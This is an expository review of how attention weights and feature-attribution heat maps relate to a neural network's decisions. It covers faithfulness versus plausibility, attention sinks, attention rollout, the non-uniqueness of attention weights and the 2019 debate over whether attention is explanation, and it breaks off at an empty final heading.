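# What attention maps and feature attribution can and cannot explain about a model's decision

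## What a heat map of a model's decision claims

A heat map of a model's decision shows one input to a neural network, with each part coloured more or less strongly according to its score. The parts can be words, pixels or the columns of a table. The scores usually come from the network's attention weights or from feature attribution methods. Attention weights set the share that each position in the input gets when the network pools information. Feature attribution methods score each input feature for its part in one output. People often read a heat map as the reason for the output, and researchers have spent years working out when that reading is correct.

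*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a typical case, a network trained to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). One reviewer was wondering fifteen minutes into a film whether to leave the theater or sleep, and ended up calling it a "waste of time". The network rated the review 0.01. The word "waste" stands out on a heat map of the network's attention weights, so it is tempting to conclude that the network rated the review negative because of that word.

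Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that emphasized different words and substituted them for the originals. They left the rest of the network unchanged, and the output was again 0.01. A reader who saw only the second map might have attributed the output to the word "was". Researchers dispute how much this substitution proves, but it does show that saying the model decided "because of" a word is imprecise. The phrase can mean at least four things here, and telling them apart requires a rough picture of how the network processes a review.

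### From text to score

A trained network is a function that runs in layers. The first layer takes the input h₀ and computes new values, h₁ = f₁(h₀), the second computes h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate values are called activations. Anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can record and overwrite every activation, though the hard part is interpreting them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

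A classifier's last layer usually produces a logit, a score with no upper or lower limit, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. With two classes, the formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. With more classes, each has its own logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The review's 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. It matters whether a heat map explains the logit or the probability, because equal steps in the logit are unequal steps in probability. Lowering the logit from 0 to −2.3 reduces the probability from 0.5 to about 0.09, while lowering it by another 2.3 reduces the probability only to about 0.01. A word that accounts for half of the logit therefore need not account for half of the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, explain the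 logit when there are several classes.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each, called its embedding. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest as repeated addition. In every layer, an attention step updates the list at each position by adding information from that position and the ones before it, in proportion to the attention weights. A feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into the probability that each token comes next. Developers train the network to predict the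 next token. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, so one input produces many attention maps. Jain and Wallace's network was recurrent, an older design that processes words in sequence, and it had a single attention weight per word.

### Four questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why the network gave the review 0.01 may want any of the following.

| Question | Applied to the review | Evidence that would answer it |
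|---|---|---|
| Influence | Which words does the score depend on, and how strongly? | Measurements, by a stated rule, of how the score responds to each word |
| What-if | Would the score have differed with "triumph" in place of "waste"? | A second run with exactly that change |
| Mechanism | Through which internal steps did the words lead to 0.01? | Changes to activations, with the score moving as the proposed steps predict |
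| World | Why did the reviewer dislike the film? | An experiment outside the network, or a defensible causal model of reviewers |

How much a word influenced a verdict and whether changing that word would flip the verdict are separate questions that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok". Highlighting "boring" ranks it above the other words, but it doesn't imply that the verdict would flip if "great" replaced it, nor would such a flip imply that "boring" ranks highest. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), changing an important feature may be neither necessary nor sufficient to change the outcome. For example, if a review is hostile throughout, replacing its harshest word may not change the verdict.

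The second run is an intervention, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and observing the result. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines this formally. Each variable in a system has an equation that computes it from other variables. To intervene on X is to replace its equation with X = x, for some chosen value x, and leave every other equation unchanged.

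Observing the system is a weaker test than changing its input. Reviews that contain "waste" may nearly always get low scores, but people who write "waste" also tend to write "boring", so the pattern would look the same even if "waste" had no effect on the network. Swapping only that word tests whether it has an effect. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case). They argue that weaker evidence does not support a stronger claim, and that an intervention shows only what happens under the conditions tested.

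One can intervene on the input or on the activations, but finding the mechanism requires intervening on the activations. Rai and colleagues retell an example in which a toy language model is given the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", split into tokens as shown, and continues with "urs". A heat map could correctly highlight the earlier "urs", but it would not show how the network arrived at its prediction. One attention head records, at the position of the earlier "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, at the final "D", reads that record and raises the logit of "urs".

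Finding activations that match such a story only begins to confirm it. Beckmann and Queloz recount how Anthropic researchers studied a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input involved the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in images or in text in several languages. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. These observations are still correlations. The researchers then held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, and the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern can drive the output, but it is harder to infer from a setting so far outside the normal range how much the pattern affects an ordinary answer.

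The world question concerns the causal structure of the thing the model is about. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that people easily overlook how this differs from the causal structure of the model itself. In the film review, the reviewer wrote "waste" because they disliked the film. Deleting the word might raise the model's score, but the reviewer would be just as disappointed.

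*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) shows the same mismatch on small simulated datasets whose causes are known. It defines a feature's effect as the average outcome when the feature is set one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome when it is set one standard deviation below. It compares these effects with scores from TreeSHAP, a standard attribution method for models made of decision trees. TreeSHAP gave a high score to a feature that the outcome itself had caused, though changing that feature would not have changed the outcome. Where X₁ acts on X₂ and X₂ acts on the outcome, TreeSHAP gave X₁ a low score, because a model that already has X₂ gains little from X₁. Yet changing X₁ would have changed the outcome a good deal. In both cases TreeSHAP correctly measured what the model used for its predictions, but its scores would have misled someone trying to work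 out which feature to change to affect the outcome.

### Attribution is a narrower task than explanation

Feature attribution addresses one form of the influence question. Sarpong and Commey define it as the task of splitting a single prediction into one number per feature, so an input with 50 words yields 50 numbers. In many methods, these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for some reference input. Explanation is much broader and may consist of similar past cases, a rule, a what-if statement or an account of internal steps. A list of numbers can't show that a feature matters only under certain conditions, or through which intermediate steps it affected the output.

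Specialists disagree about whether attribution is causal. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* describes attribution methods as ways of varying the input features to study their causal effect on the output. Joshi and colleagues class the same methods as associational because they don't intervene on the process that generated the data, and Sarpong and Commey say much the same about most of them. Much of this disagreement seems to be about which system is being studied. A method that deletes a word and reruns the network intervenes on the network, but not on the reviewers or their films. Joshi and colleagues themselves class changes to a prompt as interventions. Even within the network, such a method usually produces a summary over many changes, from which a reader cannot recover the effect of any one change.

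### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision. Such a claim can look sensible and still be false, so they distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

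Suppose nearly all the training reviews containing "theater" happened to be negative, and the network learned to use that word and ignore "waste". The review from the opening contains both words. A faithful heat map would colour "theater", but most readers would take that for a malfunction. Readers judging by looks would choose an unfaithful map that coloured "waste", and would never learn about the accidental pattern in the training data.

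A heat map can help people even if it misrepresents how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would find the maps with content words more convincing, trust the right answers more often, and so do better at their task, even though every map would be a false account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

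Even careful researchers conflate the two notions. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) first call a measure of importance faithful if it represents the true reasoning behind the decision. To make this precise, they then suppose an ideal method that sorts the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant, with a human reader's judgment as the standard. The "theater" map fails by that standard, although it is the true one.

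Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will go wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary across tasks and models.

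### Two toy models

We can check what an attribution method reports by testing it on a model small enough to write on one line, because we know exactly what such a model does. Two useful examples take inputs a and b between 0 and 1. The either-input model, f(a,b) = min(1, a+b), outputs 1 if either input is 1. The both-inputs model, f(a,b) = max(0, a+b−1), outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| a | b | Either-input model | Both-inputs model |
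|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = b = 1, both models output 1, but for different reasons. The either-input model is like a classifier given a review with two damning words, either of which is enough for a negative label. The both-inputs model is like a classifier given "not good", where the negative label requires both words.

A very small network can compute either formula. The standard building block max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and min(1, a+b) equals 1 − max(0, 1−a−b). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind as a test case for attribution methods.

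The same pair of cases appears in the theory of causation. Halpern considers a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. If the fire needed both, each event is a cause by the simplest test, because the fire would not have happened without it. If either was enough, neither event passes that test. Earlier versions of the definition that Halpern revises still count each event as a cause, while the revised version counts only the two together as a cause, and each event as part of it. So even with every equation known, definitions of "cause" differ on the either-input case, but an attribution method still has to give a and b a number each.

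## How attention weights are computed and what they leave out

The calculation inside a single attention head can be written as a one-line formula, and an attention map displays only part of that calculation.

### One head, step by step

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text and adds to it in every layer. Each attention head multiplies a position's vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at each position j, number by number, then adds up the products and divides the total by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and an attention map shows these weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

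After computing the weights, the head uses them to move information between positions. It multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, which restores it to full width. The network then adds this result and the outputs of the other heads to the running vector at position i. In most current language models, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

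Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearrange the steps after the softmax into a sum with one term per position:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O

Here x_j is the vector at position j when it enters the layer, α_ij is the attention weight from i to j, and y_i is what the head adds at position i. The function f combines the value step (W^V and b^V) with the fourth matrix (W^O). Queries and keys affect only α, and the matrices in f affect only the content that the head moves between positions. An attention map shows α but not f.

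Each head has its own map, so the standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 maps for every input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,128.

### The vectors behind the weights

Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. On the attention map, the first word looks nine times as important as the second. But if their transformed vectors f(x_j) have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the words contribute vectors of length 0.09 and 0.5, so the second contributes more than five times as much as the first.

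Kobayashi and colleagues found a systematic case of this in BERT. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded both the weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give very large weights to separator tokens, which mark where one passage ends and the next begins, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when there is no useful information for it to collect. The vector lengths support this idea. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so the vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest, and the separators contributed little despite their large weights. The pattern was weaker for the special token that opens every input (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25).

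For the remaining tokens, which are mostly ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so a map of these words is less misleading. It is still inexact because vector lengths vary. Within a typical head, they varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most uneven head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Vector length also seems to reduce the influence of common words in BERT. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's average weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

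Length is still not enough, because vectors can cancel out. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.4 and their vectors are equally long but point in opposite directions, they add nothing to the head's output. A third token with the remaining 0.2 then determines that output, even though it has the lowest weight. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) therefore multiplies three factors: the attention weight, the length of the vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. The products add up to 1, and a token's product is negative when its vector points away from the output.

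In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in these contributions for tokens after the first. Adding length raised this to 58%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, the weight explained only 8%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone checked their measure by blanking out value vectors and observing how much the model's performance dropped, and it identified the important tokens better than raw weights did. However, it measures a share of one attention layer's output, and many later steps lie between that output and the model's answer.

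### Heads with nothing to read

Softmax weights are never zero and always add up to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no position holds anything relevant to it. In trained models, most of that weight then usually goes to a token that contributes little content, called an attention sink. The sink is often the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence marker with no meaning of its own.

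*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its attention weight there. Otherwise, it puts the weight on the marker at the start of the input. In the paper's example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing by default. Researchers call this default behavior an approximate no-op ("no operation").

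Attention heads in large models often put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report that, for a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. They argue that sinks are useful because averaging over positions in layer after layer would otherwise make the vectors at those positions too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's activations if they had removed the starting marker, which is normally the first token. In small models that they trained, sinks hardly appeared with contexts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones.

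#### How sinks form

Attention sinks do not seem to have a single mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in that 2019 model to the signal that marks a token's position. The first layer amplifies this signal at position 1, and a constant term in the queries of later layers matches it, so every later position gives position 1 a high score whatever the text. In the middle and later layers, the first token normally received 56% of the attention. This fell to 2% when they replaced its position signal with that of the second token, while erasing the token's own embedding made no difference.

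In newer models, a token's identity can matter more than its position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the beginning-of-sequence marker to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models moved the sink with it. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that other architectures lack at least one of the parts they found in GPT-2 but still develop sinks.

The common cause of attention sinks is probably that softmax weights must add up to a fixed total. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyzes a task in which a model must act on a trigger token and otherwise do nothing. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that performs this task almost without error must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever the trigger is absent, while a model that replaces softmax with a function that can return zero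 need not. The theorem covers one artificial task, but changes to real architectures support the same explanation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks disappear when each head has a gate, a factor computed from the input that can shrink the head's output towards zero. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* They could not reproduce the effect in models of about a million parameters, so it may depend on scale.

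Such changes have reached deployed models, and they affect what can be plotted. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in which 69 of the 93 layers use no softmax attention. These layers carry a running summary of fixed size from token to token, so they have no attention map of the usual kind. Other designs, including DeepSeek-V4, give heads a built-in sink outside the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention.

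#### Whether sinks carry information

If heads used a sink to collect a summary of the text, a classifier should be able to identify the topic from the vector at that position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that classifiers given the vectors at the strongest sinks did no better than chance. They did better at positions that received about a thousandth as much attention. The causal mask nearly guarantees this result when the sink is a beginning-of-sequence marker. As Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*, the marker can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the input.

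Yet sinks do affect a model's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B tends to point away from those of the other tokens. The model predicted text steadily worse as they shrank this vector towards zero. They suggest that the sink cancels the sum of many small, irrelevant contributions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the dominant component of the sinks' keys lowered the scores of two audio-visual models.

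These findings are compatible. A vector that is the same for every prompt can't carry information about any particular prompt, but the network can still depend on it, as a sum depends on a constant term. A large weight on the starting marker therefore doesn't show which words mattered, even where removing the marker would damage the output.

Sinks later in the text are harder to classify. Punctuation marks can draw a lot of attention, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that they often gather context from the tokens before them. A bright full stop on a heat map may therefore mark a token that absorbs spare attention or one that summarises the sentence. In image models, sinks tend to fall on patches of background, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested removing such a sink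 from models that take both images and text. Its attention went back to the sink in the text, not to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same even though the map changed considerably.

Leaving the first token off the map and rescaling the remaining weights can make the map more misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.98 to the first token, 0.01 to "waste" and 0.01 to all the other words together. Without the first token, "waste" appears to receive half of the attention, even though the head is doing almost nothing.

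### Positions that hold more than one word

In the first layer, the vector at each position represents one token. From the second layer on, it also contains information that attention heads have added from other positions. If the vector at "good" has absorbed information about "not", a later head that attends to "good" also receives that information, but its map highlights only "good". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, observe that many published maps draw lines between words although the attention is between mixtures of words.

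Attention mixes information across positions but does not erase the original word. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple mapping from BERT's later vectors back to the input and could usually recover the right token, though less reliably in the last layers. Each token contributed less to the vector at its own position with every layer, but it typically remained the largest single contributor. At least for BERT, labelling a position with its word is a rough approximation that gets worse with depth.

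*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed a correction called attention rollout. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, and traces these proportions back through the layers to the input. Since the network adds a head's output to the vector already there, rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old one. In each layer, it averages the weights of all heads into one table W, then replaces W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents every position keeping its own content. It then multiplies the resulting tables across the layers.

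For example, a two-layer model might read the tokens "not", "good" and a full stop. In the first layer, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the full stop attends only to itself. After the halving, the vector at "good" counts as 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good". In the second layer, the full stop gives 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to itself, which become 0.45 and 0.55. Rollout then assigns 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 to "not", 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 to "good" and 0.55 to the full stop. In the second layer's raw attention map, the full stop's weight on "not" is zero.

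Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, against 0.29 for the raw weights. For a larger model that classified film reviews, they instead compared the scores with gradients, which measure the output's response to small changes in the input, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

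Rollout only corrects how information is tracked between positions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it leaves out the value and output matrices, the rescaling of vectors between steps, and the feed-forward steps. The missing matrices are the function f from the attention formula, so rollout has the same problems with length and direction as attention weights. Because all its numbers are positive, it also cannot represent one word cancelling another. For example, it would treat "not" as contributing to "good", even though "not" may have reversed the meaning.

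In deeper models, repeated averaging also tends to make the rows of the final table alike, even though each row is supposed to be the heat map for a different position. Biccari and colleagues measure how much the rows differ. When this measure is small, the map barely depends on which position it is meant to explain. In the transformers they trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry, the rows grew more alike with each layer. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a causal explanation.

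Attention sinks make this worse in current language models. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout on a network without a causal mask and warned that a mask would bias it towards early tokens. Suppose every later position gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in every layer. Rollout halves that weight, so each layer moves 40% of whatever share is still elsewhere to the first token. After ten layers, only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, is left for all the other tokens. An unadjusted rollout map of such a model would give almost all its weight to a token that carries no information about the prompt.

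### Different weights with the same output

Because attention sums the weighted vectors, different weights can produce the same output. This would be true even if every vector had the same length and every position held a single word. Suppose the transformed vectors of three tokens are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The middle token gets most of the weight in the first map and little in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

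Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a text is long enough compared with the width of a head, which is the number of entries in each of its value vectors. For example, at the last position in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head of width 128 has 1,000 weights. We want to change these weights by amounts δ₁ to δ₁₀₀₀ without changing the output.

Changing the 1,000 attention weights by amounts δ_j leaves the head's output the same if the changes cancel out in the weighted sum of the value vectors, so that Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0. Each value vector has 128 numbers, so this gives 128 linear equations. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0, which is one more equation. With 1,000 unknowns and 129 equations, at least 871 independent directions of change remain. No weight may become negative, but softmax weights are all greater than zero, so a small enough step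 in any of these directions is allowed. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output from the head, and hence the same prediction from the network.

The proof guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that they look very different from the originals. Weights can be shifted in a given direction only until one of them reaches zero, so if a head puts 0.98 on the first token and spreads the rest thinly, they may not be able to change much. With a width of 128, the proof also applies only to positions that can read from more than 129 tokens, which excludes many single sentences.

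Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof considers alternative weights without accounting for how a head computes them. A head gets its scores by multiplying queries by keys, and the width of the keys limits the rank of the full table of scores, a measure of the table's complexity. In their network the limit was 64. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner's method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each one. Every alternative would have needed a table of higher rank than the head could produce.

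This weakens the original result without overturning it. The alternatives were random, and random tables almost always have the highest possible rank, so the experiment can't rule out lower-rank alternatives within the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist for the raw scores, before softmax. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but may still not be unique.

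Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues subtract this part and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak on separator tokens then vanishes, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vectors. However, some of the remaining numbers can be negative, so they no longer work as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, offer a variant whose numbers still add up to 1, and claim to prove that these numbers are never negative. The three-token example contradicts this claim, because with vectors of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives approximately 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

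For a given network and input, an attention head computes one set of weights, and the attention map records it correctly. But other weights could produce the same output, so the map alone doesn't show that different weights would have changed the output. Testing that requires experiments that change the weights or the input.

An attention weight shows where a head reads from in one layer. In the "Mr D urs ley" example, the second head's map would correctly link the final "D" to the earlier "urs", but it would not show what the head read there or how the network used it. Finding that out requires following the vectors through the network.

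## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, three research teams tested whether attention weights identify the words that determine a text classifier's output, and they disagreed about what the results meant. Their networks were simpler than transformers. Typically, a recurrent encoder read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, an attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a final step turned the weighted sum into a prediction. The final step received only that sum, so attention weights should explain these networks' decisions if they explain any model's.

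### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and substituting different weights should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on film reviews, news articles, online posts, hospital notes and several question-answering tasks.

The first test in "Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights rank the words in an input with how two other scores rank them. One score was the word's gradient, and the other, leave-one-out, was the change in the output after deleting the word. The test measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no relation.

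On the IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two rankings ordered about 69% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On the 20 Newsgroups data, where the task was to distinguish posts about hockey from posts about baseball, τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Leave-one-out scores agreed with attention no better than gradients did, with a τ of about 0.30 on IMDB.

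Attention and gradients agreed much more closely when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, with τ rising to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the recurrent encoder weakens the agreement because it mixes information from the whole review into each word's vector, much as transformer layers do.

Low values of τ are not conclusive. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is largely noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but noise should affect every pair of measures, and gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention might still pick out the same few top words as the other measures, which τ would not show. Jain and Wallace also do not treat gradients as the truth, so a disagreement alone does not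 show which measure is wrong.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. Many other predictions also changed little, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. In their search for substitute weights, they allowed the output to change by no more than 0.01 and often found weights nearly as far from the originals as possible.

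Hospital notes were an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these notes are nearly enough to make the diagnosis. If only one or two vectors carry the evidence, taking weight off them removes that evidence from the weighted sum. In a negative film review, the encoder may have spread the sentiment over so many vectors that almost any set of weights captures it.

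### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently gave attention an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the encoder's vectors, rather than the original words, by their importance to the final step. Their classifiers assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews, with five or ten possible classes. To erase a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran the final step.

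Erasing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the class probabilities more than erasing a random one, but it rarely changed which class the network chose. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic. As in the either-input model, removing one of two sufficient inputs doesn't change the output, so an unchanged class doesn't prove that the top vector was irrelevant.

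To get around this, they erased vectors cumulatively, from the highest attention weight to the lowest, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision flipped. If the weights rank the vectors well, removing only a few should flip it. They repeated the test with the vectors ordered randomly, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

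Serrano and Smith erased the items a model attended to, one after another, until its decision changed. Erasing them in order of attention weight often took fewer erasures than random order, but ordering them by gradient frequently took fewer still. In each of the 16 models they trained with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some of the recurrent models spread their attention over hundreds of words, and their decisions often held until a large part of the text had been erased. Softmax usually concentrates the weight on a few items, so an attention map of such a model highlights a few words, even though the model would have made the same decision without them.

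Context again made a large difference. Decisions flipped much sooner in models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with no encoder, where attention generally ranked the vectors at least as well as gradients did.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their test can show that a better ranking than attention exists, but not how far attention is from the best ranking, because finding the smallest set of vectors that flips a decision would mean trying every combination.

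### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from substituted weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce the substitutes.

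Jain and Wallace had written that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the review's low rating. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one, so a second attention map does not make the first one false. They found it unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, because the average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single score.

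#### Whether the network needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention improved the classifiers. They trained versions of the networks that gave every word the same weight, and compared them with the originals on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups.

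"Attention is not not Explanation" dropped 20 Newsgroups and another news dataset from its later experiments, on the grounds that a network that hardly needs attention is a poor place to test whether attention explains anything. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's case, because their lowest correlations came from 20 Newsgroups. Their correlation of 0.37 on IMDB is harder to dismiss, though even there the network performed only slightly worse with equal weights.

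Another check compared attention across networks that differed only in their random starting values. Eight such networks attended to much the same words in short film reviews, but their attention often differed considerably on notes from patients without diabetes. One network's attention map for such a note therefore partly reflects chance in training, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these notes less surprising.

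#### Transferring the weights to a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether learned attention weights contain useful information by transferring them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. Arbitrary weights should not help this model. They compared four sets of weights: equal weights, weights learned by the simple model itself, weights from the original recurrent network, and weights from an "adversarial" network. They trained the adversarial network to reproduce the original's predictions while attending to different words. Unlike the earlier substitutes, its attention weights came from one set of parameters that had to work for every text.

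| Source of the weights | IMDB reviews | Short reviews | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The numbers are the simple model's F1 scores. On all four datasets, the original network's weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights were much worse on three datasets but did as well as the originals on the anemia notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that because these notes contain a few telling words and most patients belong to one class, the adversarial network could not move its attention as far from the original, and its weights stayed more useful.

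The comparison shows that learned weights are useful to another model, but it does not by itself show that the original network relied on the words they highlight. The adversarial network's results also support the case against treating attention as explanation. It matched the original's performance on IMDB, scoring 0.905, although its attention was a poor guide for the simple model. A network can therefore classify film reviews accurately while its attention map highlights the wrong words, and developers can train models to show misleading attention. On the diabetes notes, however, attention this different reduced performance, and the adversarial network's F1 was only 0.690.

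#### What survives of each position

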